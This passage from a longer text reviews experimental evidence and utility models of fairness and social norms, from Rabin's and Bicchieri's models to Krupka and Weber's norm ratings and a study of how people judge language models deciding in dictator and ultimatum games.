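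Still, changing the context does not always have a large effect. Carpenter and Robbett (2022), in *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences*, asked 399 people to make 45 choices between divisions of money. About half had a possible excuse for selfishness, because a computer might cut them off within ten seconds and impose the option that paid them more. The estimated weights on other people's payoffs were nearly the same with and without the excuse, although the excuse reduced the number of people who counted as strong altruists.

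Other participants also rated how socially appropriate each choice was. When the model left out these ratings, the average person appeared willing to give up about 52 cents to raise a poorer person's payoff by a dollar. Including the ratings lowered that estimate to about 32 cents. People seem to care about both outcomes and what is appropriate, so a model that includes only outcomes exaggerates how much they care about outcomes.

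### Adding intentions to the utility function

Someone who refuses 8–2 when the proposer could have offered 5–5 may be punishing a mean intention. In 1993 the economist Matthew Rabin proposed a utility function that includes such reactions. Bicchieri sets out the model, which starts by measuring how kind one player is to another:

kindness = (what the other player gets − the fair amount) / (the most − the least the other player could have got)

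The fair amount is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs the first player could have given the second, leaving out outcomes that are worse for one player and better for neither. If the first player's choice cannot affect the second's payoff, kindness is zero. A player's utility is then

U = own money + K + K × k

where K is how kind the player believes the other is being, and k is how kind the player is in return. When K is negative, the last term is larger if k is negative too, so the player gains something by responding to meanness with meanness. Because K and k depend on what the players believe about each other, the same payoffs can have different utilities.

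This easily explains Blount's results, since a random device has no intentions to punish, but it explains only some of Falk and colleagues' results. Suppose the proposer expects the responder to accept either offer. If the alternative is 5–5, the responder can get 2 or 5, so the fair amount is 3.5 and the kindness of offering 2 is (2 − 3.5)/3 = −0.5. If the alternative is 10–0, the fair amount is 1 and the kindness is (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5. The model correctly predicts that responders will be more willing to accept in the second case.

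When the alternative is 2–8, the fair amount is 5 and the kindness is (2 − 5)/6, which is also −0.5. The offer is therefore equally unkind under the formula in both cases, yet 44 per cent of responders refused it when the alternative was 5–5 and 27 per cent when it was 2–8. This may be because few people expect a proposer to accept two dollars so that a stranger can have eight. The formula sets the fair amount at the midpoint of the responder's possible payoffs, while the responders seem to have had their own idea of what the proposer ought to do.

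A concern with intentions does not explain why 9 per cent refused an 8–2 split when the only alternative would have given them less. Falk and colleagues conclude that models based only on intentions or only on payoffs fail, but that models combining the two are consistent with their data.

The recipient in the dictator game makes no choices and so can be neither kind nor unkind. K in Rabin's model is therefore zero, and only the dictator's own money matters. The model predicts that everyone in Dana and colleagues' experiment would take the $6, whether or not they knew the recipient's payoff.

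The model also permits many equilibria, because it does not restrict what players may believe about each other. Bicchieri argues that people judge intentions as good or bad relative to background expectations, so a theory of intentions must explain where those expectations come from.

### Putting the context into the outcome

A more general defence is to describe outcomes in more detail. People may have stable preferences over payoffs together with the process that produced them. Losing a lottery and receiving a stingy offer could then be different outcomes, even if both leave a person with two dollars.

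The economist Amartya Sen gave an example of why such descriptions can be reasonable. A guest offered a fruit basket with one apple left politely takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. The guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second, but the choices are consistent if taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of several. Economists call such choices menu-dependent, because the ranking of two options depends on what else is available. Dictators' choices can be menu-dependent too, since dictators give less when they can also take money from the recipient.

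In Falk and colleagues' game, the responder could always accept or refuse, while the proposer's options varied. The responder judged the offer by what the proposer had passed up. A modeller could therefore assign different utilities to receiving two dollars from someone who could have offered five and receiving two dollars from someone who could have offered nothing.

A utility function that records how an outcome was decided may still not capture fairness judgements, because people disagree about whether the process is fair. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez that Spiekermann describes, proposers could offer 5–5, offer 8–2 or have a coin toss decide between them. The coin toss favours the proposer on average, and 81 per cent of proposers considered it fair, compared with 51 per cent of responders. The utility function would also need to specify whether the person judging the coin toss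 stood to gain from it.

The more serious problem is that a modeller who lets β take a separate value in each context cannot predict choices in a context before observing some there. β can be above 0.2 when dictators know the recipient's payoff and below 0.2 when they do not, which removes the contradiction in Dana and colleagues' results. But these two values place no limit on β in a third context, where some value will fit whatever people choose between 6–1 and 5–5. A machine that learned a separate weight for every context would have the same problem, however well it fitted the choices it had already seen.

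To avoid this, the modeller has to specify in advance which features of a context matter and how they affect choices. Critics of fixed weights have to do the same. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues object that Dana and colleagues did not specify which psychological mechanism made people less generous, so their explanation may be impossible to refute. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues propose separating three mechanisms: fear of looking bad to others, a changed perception of the norm, and anticipated guilt. Experiments can help distinguish them. Larson and Capra's dictators, for example, became less generous even though the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what, so fear of the experimenters' disapproval cannot be the whole explanation.

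Restricting the relevant features also makes a model testable. A model that adds only the proposer's intentions and alternatives to the payoffs predicts that responders will treat a low offer the same way when the players are called buyer and seller. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, buyers accepted low offers more readily than such a model would predict, although the sellers had chosen those offers freely and could have offered more.

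## Fairness as a conditional preference to follow a norm

Bicchieri argues that the buyers who accepted low offers did so because people apply different rules to a sale and to a gift, so a seller who keeps most of the money may not be breaking any rule. On this view, people care about following the rule that applies, and they want an equal split only when that rule requires one.

### What makes a rule a social norm

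Bicchieri's definition covers situations where people can gain by cooperating but are tempted to act selfishly. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people meet these conditions:

- They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of this kind.
- They prefer to follow it if they believe that enough other people follow it and that enough other people expect them to follow it.

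Bicchieri calls a belief about what others do an empirical expectation and a belief about what others expect of oneself a normative expectation. Some people may also need to believe that others could punish them for breaking the rule.

Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist without anybody following it. Suppose everyone in a block of flats would take a turn cleaning the stairs if the others did, but each resident thinks the others have stopped. The norm exists under Bicchieri's definition, but nobody cleans. If the residents learned that their neighbours were willing, they might start cleaning even though their preferences hadn't changed.

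A taste for fairness does not depend on such beliefs. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe an experiment in which Bicchieri and Xiao told dictators what earlier participants had done, what earlier participants thought people ought to do, or both. Each kind of message affected how much the dictators gave. When the two messages conflicted, only the one about what people had done affected giving. Someone with a fixed dislike of inequality would have had no reason to respond to either message.

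Bicchieri proposed another test, in which a dictator chooses between a $6–$1 split and a $5–$5 split, knowing that the recipient is unaware of the game. The equal split costs the dictator $1 whether or not the recipient knows, so a taste for equality should have the same effect in both cases. Bicchieri predicted that a large majority would take the $6, because the recipient expects nothing. The definition doesn't imply this prediction, though, since a dictator might still believe that people in general expect an equal split.

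### The utility function

In Bicchieri's model, a person's utility is their own payoff minus *k* times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to anyone but the person who broke it. The number *k* is the person's sensitivity to the norm and cannot be negative.

In the ultimatum game, the norm specifies an amount N that the proposer ought to offer. An offer of x that falls short of N costs the responder N − x. If the sum to be divided is M and the responder accepts, the utilities are

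Proposer: U = M − x − k · max(N − x, 0)

Responder: U = x − k · max(N − x, 0)

Each player has their own *k*. If the responder refuses, both utilities are zero. The responder should therefore accept an offer below N if

x − k(N − x) ≥ 0

which rearranges to

x ≥ kN / (1 + k)

A responder with k = 1 accepts $2.50 or more when the norm is $5, and $1.50 or more when it is $3. The threshold is always below N, so nobody refuses an offer that meets the norm.

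Each extra dollar a proposer offers costs them a dollar and reduces the penalty by *k* dollars. A proposer with *k* above 1 therefore offers N, while one with *k* below 1 offers as little as the responder is likely to accept. If *k* is exactly 1, any acceptable offer up to N is equally good.

These formulas assume that the proposer and responder already have the relevant expectations. In a later version, Bicchieri and Sontuoso multiply *k* by a factor that equals one if the person believes that everyone else will follow some rule, and zero otherwise. When the factor is zero, the person's utility depends only on their own money.

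### Complying without caring about equality

A proposer with k = 0 has $10 to divide in an ultimatum game and believes that the norm is an equal split. If she thinks the responder has k = 4, she expects any offer below $4 to be refused, so she offers $4. In a dictator game she would give nothing. A machine given only her ultimatum offer might infer that she cares about equality, when she only wants to avoid a refusal.

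Suppose another proposer has k = 2. He offers $5 if he thinks the norm requires an equal split, and $3 if he thinks it requires only $3 from a seller. He would give up money to follow the norm even when nobody can punish him, but he has no separate wish for equality. His behaviour would also change if he stopped believing that others followed the norm.

An experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez suggests that some people follow a fairness norm only when others can tell whether they do. Proposers could offer 5–5, offer 8–2, or let a coin toss choose between the two. Most participants believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin toss fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders knew about it and could see whether it had been used. When responders did not know that the coin was an option, proposers chose 5–5 much more often than the coin. When responders knew about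 the coin but could not tell whether an 8–2 split had come from it, 8–2 was the most common choice. The responders' expectations and their ability to detect a breach changed across these conditions, while the proposers' monetary options stayed the same.

### Inequity aversion as a special case

Fehr and Schmidt's model follows from Bicchieri's if the norm is always an equal split. With N = M/2 and k = 2α, the responder's utility from an offer of up to half is

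x − 2α(M/2 − x) = x − α(M − 2x)

This is Fehr and Schmidt's formula for someone who is M − 2x behind. The acceptance threshold also becomes the same:

kN / (1 + k) = αM / (1 + 2α)

For the proposer, k = 2β gives

M − x − 2β(M/2 − x) = M − x − β(M − 2x)

The proposer's switch to an equal split at k = 1 therefore corresponds to β = 1/2. For offers above half, Fehr and Schmidt, unlike Bicchieri, subtract a penalty for the reversed inequality. The two models still predict the same choices, because no proposer wants to offer more than half and every responder would accept such an offer.

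Bicchieri's model uses one number, *k*, where Fehr and Schmidt use two, α and β. If a person has the same *k* as a proposer and as a responder, their α and β must be equal, but Blanco and colleagues found that the two weights were unrelated. The tasks used to measure α and β may have brought different norms to mind, and Bicchieri allows *k* to vary between norms. Someone might care a great deal about equality and much less about rewarding merit. Letting *k* vary makes the model more realistic, but a machine would then have to learn a separate *k* for each norm.

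### Sales and earned roles

Hoffman and colleagues varied both the description of the ultimatum game and the way players got their roles. Bicchieri gives the approximate percentage of first movers who offered at least $4 out of $10:

| Description of the game | No contest for roles | Roles earned in a quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Divide $10 | 85 | 60 |
| Sale | 50 | 45 |

Hoffman and colleagues found that describing the game as a sale, rather than as a task of dividing $10, significantly lowered offers, and that adding the contest alone did too. Combining the two changes had no significant further effect. This makes sense if either change gives the first mover an accepted reason to keep more, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a further effect.

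The norm model can also explain why buyers did not refuse the lower offers more often. The acceptance threshold is a fixed fraction of the norm N, so if N and the offers fall by the same proportion, the same number of people will refuse. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, by contrast, becoming a buyer would have to make a person less averse to being behind, and the seller would have to anticipate this.

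Fear of refusal cannot explain all the difference. Hoffman and colleagues also ran the sale as a dictator game, in which the buyer had to accept any price. Sellers who had earned their role still left buyers less than other sellers did. Only 4 per cent of those who had earned it left $4, and none left $5. But the instructions told these sellers that they had earned the right to their role, and Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have taken this as a hint about how to behave.

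*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews evidence from other experiments that the words used to describe an action affect people's behaviour, especially words that raise moral concerns. Norms are one way to explain these effects, but the modeller still has to specify which words bring which norm to mind.

### Chips with different values

Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, had players divide chips that could be worth more to one player than to the other. In one version, each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. An equal division of the chips then gave the proposer three times as much money, and an equal division of the money required the proposer to give the responder 75 per cent of the chips.

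Bicchieri reports what happened when different players knew about the difference:

| Who knew both values | Average offer, per cent of chips | Offers refused, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proposer | 47 | 8 |
| Only the responder | 46 | 34 |
| Both, in the first three rounds | 54 | 52 |

When both players knew what a chip was worth to each of them, the average offer rose to 64 per cent by the tenth round. A responder who does not know the proposer's value will see half the chips as an equal split. Once both values are known, the responder can argue for 75 per cent and the proposer for 50. Kagel and colleagues concluded that offers generally reflected a self-serving definition of fairness. Nobody should refuse an offer of 54 per cent if the norm is half the chips, but a responder with *k* above about 2.6 should refuse it if the norm is 75 per cent.

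Knowledge also affected how responders judged the proposer. Kagel and colleagues found that responders were more likely to refuse an unequal division of money when the proposer had intended it than when it was clearly unintentional. In Bicchieri's terms, a proposer who does not know the values may be trying to follow the norm.

The generous offers from proposers who alone knew the values do not favour either model, as Bicchieri acknowledges, because even a selfish proposer has a stronger reason to avoid refusal when more money is at stake. The models differ over who would willingly offer 75 per cent of the chips. The proposer gives up $3 for every dollar the responder gains, so offering N requires a *k* above 3 in the norm model, while Fehr and Schmidt's model requires a β above 3/4. Someone with β = 0.8 would therefore divide the money equally in both this game and the ordinary one, whereas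 someone with *k* = 1.6, the equivalent value in the ordinary game, would do so only in the ordinary game. Almost nobody offered 75 per cent, which fits the norm model but could also mean that few people have such a high β.

Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, studied the effect of information more systematically in a game where buyers made offers to sellers. They measured inequality as the buyer's share of the gains minus the seller's, or zero if the seller did at least as well or refused the offer. In the last ten rounds, average inequality was about 10 percentage points when both sides knew the buyer's value and the seller's cost, 20 when one side lacked this information and 25 when both lacked it. Sellers were more willing to accept an unfair split if the buyer had not known it was unfair. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicted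 these changes poorly. The norm model could accommodate them, but only with an account of how a norm changes when people know less.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

The norm may also differ between communities. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports average ultimatum offers from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamelara of Indonesia. Averages in industrial societies are usually close to 44 per cent. Lamelara whale hunters go to sea in canoes with crews of a dozen or more and need ways to share their catch, while Machiguenga families produce most of what they need themselves.

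Across the societies, the importance of cooperation in production and people's reliance on markets together explained 68 per cent of the variation in average offers. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and relative wealth did not predict how much a person offered. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players looked for a familiar situation that resembled the game. The Orma of Kenya, for example, quickly named a public-good game after *harambee*, their practice of contributing to village projects such as schools, and gave 58 per cent of their stakes.

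These results show that communities differ, but not whether they differ in N, in *k* or in both. The Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania both share meat extensively. Ache hunters often leave their kill at the edge of the camp and claim to have caught nothing, leaving it for others to find and share. In the game, 94 per cent of Ache proposers offered more than 40 per cent, although no responder refused an offer. Many Hadza hunters try to avoid sharing but give in because they fear gossip or exclusion. Hadza proposers made offers close to those that would earn them the most money, and responders refused 24 per cent of offers.

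One interpretation is that both groups have a norm of equal sharing but the Ache have a higher *k*. A person with *k* = 0.8 would not willingly offer half but would still refuse an offer of less than 22 per cent of the sum. This could describe many Hadza players, though a different norm might also fit their choices.

Like Fehr and Schmidt's model, Bicchieri's cannot explain why Au and Gnau responders in Papua New Guinea refused very generous offers about as often as unfair ones. Her formula has no penalty for offers above N. Raising N would make responders refuse more low offers, but it would not make them prefer a small gift to a large one. To explain these refusals, the responder's payoff would have to include the obligations that come with a large gift.

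### When people do not agree on a norm

The ordinary dictator game may not have a settled norm. In Bicchieri's questionnaire at Carnegie Mellon, most of the 126 students considered an equal split fair but expected other people to keep everything. Nearly 56 per cent said no division would be excessively greedy. About 20 per cent objected to keeping all ten dollars, and another 15 per cent to keeping six or more. Some answers were hard to reconcile, as 24 of the 70 students who said no division was greedy would still have cancelled at least one.

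Under Bicchieri's definition, a student who expects others to keep everything does not meet a condition for following a norm of equal division, even if they think equal division is fair. The model then predicts that the student will keep everything, which matches the most common choice in dictator games but not the choices of people who give some of the money away.

Even if everybody accepts a norm of equal division, the model predicts that dictators with *k* above 1 will give half and those with *k* below 1 nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's model has the same problem. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a formula by Benjamin, Choi and Strickland that allows for gifts in between. A person chooses

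x* = (1 − w)x₀ + w·x_C

where x₀ is what they would privately prefer to give, x_C is what their social group prescribes, and w is the weight they put on conforming. A dictator who would prefer to give nothing, belongs to a group that prescribes $5 and has w = 0.4 gives $2. The formula works because each further step away from the prescription hurts more than the last.

### Choosing the norm after seeing the data

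The norm model can fit any single offer. If a proposer offers $1.50 out of $10, a modeller can set *N* to $1.50 and assume that *k* is above 1. If the next proposer offers $4, the modeller can set *N* to $4. Refusals do not determine *N* and *k* either, because a responder who refuses offers below $2.50 could have *N* = $5 and *k* = 1, or *N* = $3 and *k* = 5.

Bicchieri acknowledges that if N stays fixed, *k* would have to be both above and below 0.25 to account for the dictators who avoided learning the recipient's payoff. Her solution is that the norm of giving no longer seems to apply when the payoff is unknown. This is plausible, but if most dictators had checked the payoff, a modeller could have explained that by proposing a norm of finding out whom one's choices might harm.

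The model makes testable predictions if the modeller fixes N in advance. For example, it predicts that responders will accept offers that meet the norm, and that people will become more selfish when they learn that others no longer follow it.

One way to specify N is to ask people what the norm is, rather than infer it from the choices the model is supposed to explain. Bicchieri and Sontuoso give an example from a trust game, in which an investor can send money to a trustee, who can send some back. When investors started with twice as much money as trustees, most trustees returned nothing. They might have been following a norm of equality or just using it as an excuse to keep the money. Bicchieri and Mercier therefore asked people with no stake in the game, who agreed that equality mattered more here than returning the favour.

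A theory can also specify the norm's content itself. *Aversion to norm-breaking* (López-Pérez, 2008) assumes a single norm that combines efficiency and equality. Anyone who has internalised it loses γ × r units of utility by breaking it, where γ is their sensitivity and r is the number of players who have respected it. With γ = 2, breaking the norm reduces utility by 6 if three others have complied and by 2 if only one has. This includes part of Bicchieri's conditional preference, but the norm's content stays the same when the experimenter calls the players buyer and seller.

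*A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2021) instead derives the norm from the available outcomes. Each player is dissatisfied with an outcome to the extent that other outcomes would have been better for them, and the best outcome according to the norm is the one with the least total dissatisfaction.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work for the 8–2 offers in Falk and colleagues' experiment. It assumes that the utility of money is its square root, so an extra dollar matters more to someone who has less. If the alternative is 5–5, the responder's dissatisfaction with 8–2 is √5 − √2, or about 0.82, and the proposer's dissatisfaction with 5–5 is √8 − √5, or about 0.59, so the equal split is better. If the alternative is 2–8, total dissatisfaction is 1.41 with either outcome, so they tie. If the alternative is 10–0, total dissatisfaction is 0.33 with 8–2 and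 1.41 with 10–0, so 8–2 is better. Responders refused 8–2 most often when the alternative was 5–5, less often when it was 2–8, and least often when it was 10–0. The calculation did not use these refusals to choose the norm.

A norm derived only from the available payoffs would still be the same for a sale and a gift of ten dollars. *A Model of Social Duties* (Ellingsen and Mohlin, 2022) distinguishes a duty to respect what people are entitled to from a duty to promote their well-being. In one version of the model, the modeller specifies the entitlements for each situation. In another, they follow from features of the situation, which could include having earned a role. To predict sellers' offers, the modeller would need to decide before the experiment how much of the ten dollars a good quiz score entitles someone to keep.

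## Measuring what a group agrees is appropriate

A modeller who picks the norm after seeing people's choices can explain any choice, so modellers need to measure the norm separately. Asking people for their own opinions is not enough, because a social norm is a judgement that members of a group know they share. Krupka and Weber instead paid people to predict one another's answers in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013).

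### Paying people to match each other

Raters read about a situation in which someone must choose among several actions. They rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. In the practice example, a person finds a wallet in a coffee shop and can take it, leave it, give it to the manager or ask whose it is. At the end of the session, the experimenter picks one situation and one action at random and pays a bonus of $5 or $10 to every rater who gave that action its most common rating in the session.

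Suppose a rater sees nothing wrong with keeping eight dollars out of ten but expects most people to mark it as somewhat inappropriate. She is more likely to earn the bonus if she marks it that way too. Raters would earn the bonus for any answer they all gave, so they need a common reference point, and Krupka and Weber assume that the norm provides one. They left out a neutral option because raters might have settled on it just because it was in the middle.

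The researchers score the four marks as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and take the average for each action, N(a). A person's utility from action a is then

u(a) = V(payoff) + γN(a)

where V is the value of the money the person receives and γ is their norm sensitivity. In Bicchieri's formula, N was the amount a proposer ought to offer. Here every action has its own rating, so two actions can leave everyone with the same money and still differ in N.

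### Giving and taking

Krupka and Weber used this method to compare two versions of a ten-dollar dictator game. In the giving version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other person with nothing. In the taking version, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions in whole dollars.

The 199 raters never played the game, and each rated only one of the two versions. Some of their average ratings were:

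| Final money, dictator–recipient | Giving version | Taking version |
|---|---|---|
| $10–$0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9–$1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8–$2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6–$4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5–$5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $4–$6 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Raters judged the equal split most appropriate and keeping everything least appropriate in both versions. But they judged dictators who ended up with six to nine dollars more harshly if those dictators had taken money to get there. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more dictators would split equally in the taking version. They also predicted that, among dictators who left the other person less than half, more would leave nothing in the taking version, because the rating for keeping everything is closer there to the ratings for the other unequal divisions.

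Another 106 students made the choice privately with real money. Excluding nine who gave away more than half, 17 per cent split equally in the giving version and 37 per cent in the taking version. Among those who kept more than half, 40 per cent left the other person nothing in the giving version and 52 per cent did so in the taking version. Krupka and Weber's 2008 working paper, which had 115 raters and fewer dictators in the giving version, reported equal splits of 18 and 37 per cent. The larger sample barely changed this result but strengthened the evidence for the second prediction.

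A simplified case shows how behaviour can change while γ stays the same. Suppose V is just the number of dollars, and the dictator can choose only 9–1 or 5–5. The equal split costs the dictator $4. It improves the rating by 0.87 + 0.64 = 1.51 in the giving version and by 0.93 + 0.83 = 1.76 in the taking version. The dictator therefore splits equally if

γ > 4/1.51 ≈ 2.65 when giving

γ > 4/1.76 ≈ 2.27 when taking

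Someone with γ = 2.35 keeps nine dollars in the first version and five in the second. The working paper's slightly different ratings give thresholds of 4/1.61 ≈ 2.48 and 4/1.80 ≈ 2.22, so this person makes the same choices under those ratings.

With all eleven divisions available, the main temptation is to keep the full ten dollars, and only people with γ between about 2.73 and 2.99 switch. Krupka and Weber estimated a weight of 0.656 on each dollar and 1.858 on the rating, so the average dictator's γ is about 2.83 when V is measured in dollars, which is within this range. Ratings run from −1 to 1, so the average dictator would give up about $5.66 to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one.

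The fit is far from perfect, though. If V is linear, these ratings imply that a dictator should either keep everything or split equally, whatever their γ, but 24 of the 52 dictators in the giving version shared between one and four dollars. The estimation treats these choices as random variation under the softmax rule. With the estimated weights, the rule predicts that about 19 per cent of all dictators split equally when giving and 27 per cent when taking. The actual figures were 15 and 33 per cent. A fixed γ combined with measured norms therefore predicts the direction of the change but less than half of its size.

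### Deriving the ratings from payoffs

Raters would be unnecessary if the payoffs alone determined what people consider appropriate. In the basic form of Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, the total dissatisfaction with outcome a is

D(a) = Σ over players i, Σ over outcomes b, of max(uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a), 0)

where uᵢ(a) is player i's utility from the money they get in a. The outcome with the lowest D is the most appropriate.

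If the utility of money is its square root, D in the ten-dollar dictator game is about 5.8 for the equal split, 6.2 for 6–4, 12.6 for 9–1 and 22.5 for 10–0. The raters ranked these splits in the same order. But the formula gives 4–6 the same score as 6–4, whereas the raters clearly preferred the dictator who gave away more than half. The formula also gives the same scores in the giving and taking versions, because the final payoffs are identical. A theory that distinguishes the two versions would have to include who had the money to begin with and how much that matters.

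### The same weight in other games

Krupka and Weber also collected ratings for games that other researchers had run. In an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, sharing fell by about half when dictators could instead take $10 and leave without the other person hearing about the game. Raters gave leaving this way an average of −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping all $10 in the ordinary game. Krupka and Weber estimated from these choices that dictators would pay about $5.68 to move from the bottom of the scale to the top, almost the same as in their own experiment.

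The estimate was only $2.67 for an experiment by List in which dictators divided $5 and could also take a dollar from the other person. The test did not show that the weights differed between experiments, but List's experiment had only 70 dictators, so the estimates were imprecise. Weights from the ten-dollar games predicted too much fairness in the five-dollar games. The researchers expect that much higher stakes would also require different weights.

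Ratings can also help explain why dictators avoid learning what their choice does to the other person. In the 2008 ratings, knowingly taking $6 and leaving $1 scored −0.66, taking the $6 without looking scored 0.19, and the $5–$5 split scored 0.96. If V is linear, a dictator with γ = 1 who knows the payoffs prefers the equal split, which has a utility of 5.96, to taking the $6, which has a utility of 5.34. But the same dictator prefers taking the $6 without looking, which has a utility of 6.19, to that equal split.

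However, the dictator could also look and then decide. The raters did not judge taking $6 when it turns out to leave the other person with $5, but suppose its rating is close to 1. Looking is then worth about 5.5 + 0.96γ on average and not looking 6 + 0.19γ, so anyone with γ above about 0.65 should look. Choosing the equal split when payoffs are known requires γ above 0.62, so hardly anyone should do that and yet choose not to look when payoffs are hidden. Krupka and Weber report that their estimated weights predict widespread ignorance in this game, but those predictions allow for random choice, and a dictator with the average γ who made no errors would look first.

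### Does each person have a stable γ?

These estimates give one γ for a whole group, which may not describe any individual well. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) therefore measured each person's willingness to follow a rule in a task that affected nobody else, and compared it with what that person did in a game.

In one task, a stick figure walks across a screen and stops at five red traffic lights. Each light turns green after five seconds, but the participant can press a button to walk on at any time. Participants start with €8 and lose eight cents a second, so waiting at every light costs €2. The instructions say, "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green", and mention no penalty for breaking it. The experiment had 600 participants. Of those who read this sentence, 62.5 per cent waited at least 25 seconds in total, compared with 12.5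 per cent when the instructions described the lights without calling waiting a rule.

Someone who cares only about how money is divided has no reason to wait. If people have a general norm sensitivity, though, those who wait longer should also follow norms more closely in other settings. The evidence for this varied between the four games:

- In the public-good game, the researchers secretly grouped people with others who had waited for a similar time. Both kinds of group started by contributing 58 per cent of their money. By the tenth round, the groups that had waited longer were contributing 64 per cent and the others 29 per cent. In mixed groups, a person's waiting time did not predict how much they contributed.
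- In the trust game, groups that had waited longer returned a larger share of the money, but did not send more in the first place.
- In the dictator game, waiting time was weakly correlated with giving, at 0.19. The tenth of dictators who had waited longest gave nearly twice as much as the tenth who had waited least, but each of these groups contained only seven people.
- In the ultimatum game, waiting time did not predict offers. Responders at the two extremes had different minimum acceptable offers, about €5 and €2 out of €16, but across all responders the correlation was close to zero.

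Even if γ is fixed, waiting time need not predict behaviour in every game. A proposer who fears refusal will make a generous offer even with a γ of zero. If the norm in a public-good game is to contribute as long as others do, people who respect it will stop contributing when others free ride. Raters judged low contributions less harshly when the rest of the group had contributed little, which supports this reading of the norm.

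The weak correlations may also reflect a crude measure. More than half of the participants waited at every light, and the task cannot show which of them would have paid more to follow the rule. In a later version, participants put balls into one of two buckets, and the bucket named by the rule paid half as much as the other. Behaviour in this task correlated with giving in the dictator game at 0.41.

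*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) tested the same idea on a larger scale, with 14,034 participants. In the main online task, waiting at one traffic light cost people about half of their possible earnings. They were alone and anonymous, and breaking the rule hurt nobody. Between 55 and 70 per cent followed it anyway. The rates were lower among people who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them. An abstract version without a traffic light produced similar results.

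The researchers then asked some participants what they would do depending on how many others disapproved of breaking the rule, and asked a separate group what they would do depending on how many others followed it. The table gives the percentage of people with each pattern of answers:

| Pattern | Depending on others' disapproval | Depending on others' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 19 | 20 |
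| Never follow it | 29 | 34 |
| Follow it once enough others disapprove or comply | 30 | 31 |
| No steady increase | 22 | 15 |

About a fifth of people act as if they have a high γ regardless of what others do or think. For nearly a third, a single γ is not enough, because they follow the rule only when those around them do. This resembles Bicchieri's conditional preference, which Krupka and Weber's formula leaves out. An agent could still represent such a person with fixed parameters, but these would have to include the level of compliance at which the person starts to follow the rule.

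Other people's behaviour can also change N. When participants repeated the task alone, 77 per cent followed the rule, but only 55 per cent did after watching six others break it. In a separate test, seeing violations made breaking the rule seem less inappropriate, while following it seemed as appropriate as before. A machine could not determine from the drop in compliance alone whether people had become less sensitive to the norm or had come to see breaking it as less serious.

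The most direct evidence of consistency is an experiment, cited by Gächter and colleagues, in which the same people did the ball task twice, a month apart. About 61 per cent followed the rule the first time and 62 per cent the second, and individuals' tendencies were stable, so a person's willingness to follow an arbitrary rule seems to last at least a month. The four games give much weaker grounds for using that measurement as the person's γ for every other norm.

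### When a language model decides

When an AI agent acts for someone, the people affected may not judge it by the standards they apply to humans. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) tested this on 2,658 people using Krupka and Weber's method. In the first of two experiments, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half read about a person making the decision, and half about a person who had delegated it to a language model.

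Raters judged the equal split to be the most appropriate choice in both cases. But they judged the language model's choice less appropriate in eight of the eleven divisions, including the equal split, which they rated about 0.20 points lower on the scale from −1 to 1. The ratings did not differ significantly when the model gave away £8 or more.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to refuse offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it about as appropriate for a language model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. Overall, they rated a person's refusal as more appropriate when the offer came from a language model than when it came from a human, but the difference was clear only for offers above half and was not significant for low offers.

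A designer who copied the ratings for humans into an agent would therefore identify the most appropriate division correctly but overestimate how much people would approve of the agent choosing it. The equal split was rated about 0.20 points lower for machines than for humans, while keeping everything was rated only about 0.10 lower. This narrower gap matters because only the differences between ratings affect which action has the highest utility. With γ fixed, an agent that used the ratings for machines would have slightly less reason to split equally than one that used the ratings for humans, so people's greater disapproval of machines could make the agent a little more selfish on its user's behalf.

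The general drop would matter more if the agent could also hand the decision back to its user. The agent would then need a rating for that option, which Niszczota and Antoniou did not ask for. Their results show that N depends on who acts as well as on the action, so a designer cannot assume that a table of human norms applies unchanged to a machine.

### Where the ratings can mislead

An average rating can hide disagreement. When a dictator gave away all ten dollars in Krupka and Weber's giving version, 43 per cent of raters marked this as very appropriate and 26 per cent as very inappropriate. The average of 0.18 looks like mild approval, though few raters expressed it. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tested whether raters would match on an answer that stood out instead of on the norm. They found the method robust when people had clear expectations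 about what was appropriate, but more vulnerable when there was less consensus.

This weakens some of the explanations above. Raters disagreed about dictators who left quietly with $10 and about those who took $6 without looking. In the second case, about 30 per cent of raters chose each of the top three marks. The norm ratings are supposed to explain why people stop sharing in these two cases. But people might stop sharing because the disagreement lets each dictator pick a convenient view of what is allowed. An agent should therefore store the whole distribution of ratings, since the average alone would hide this disagreement.

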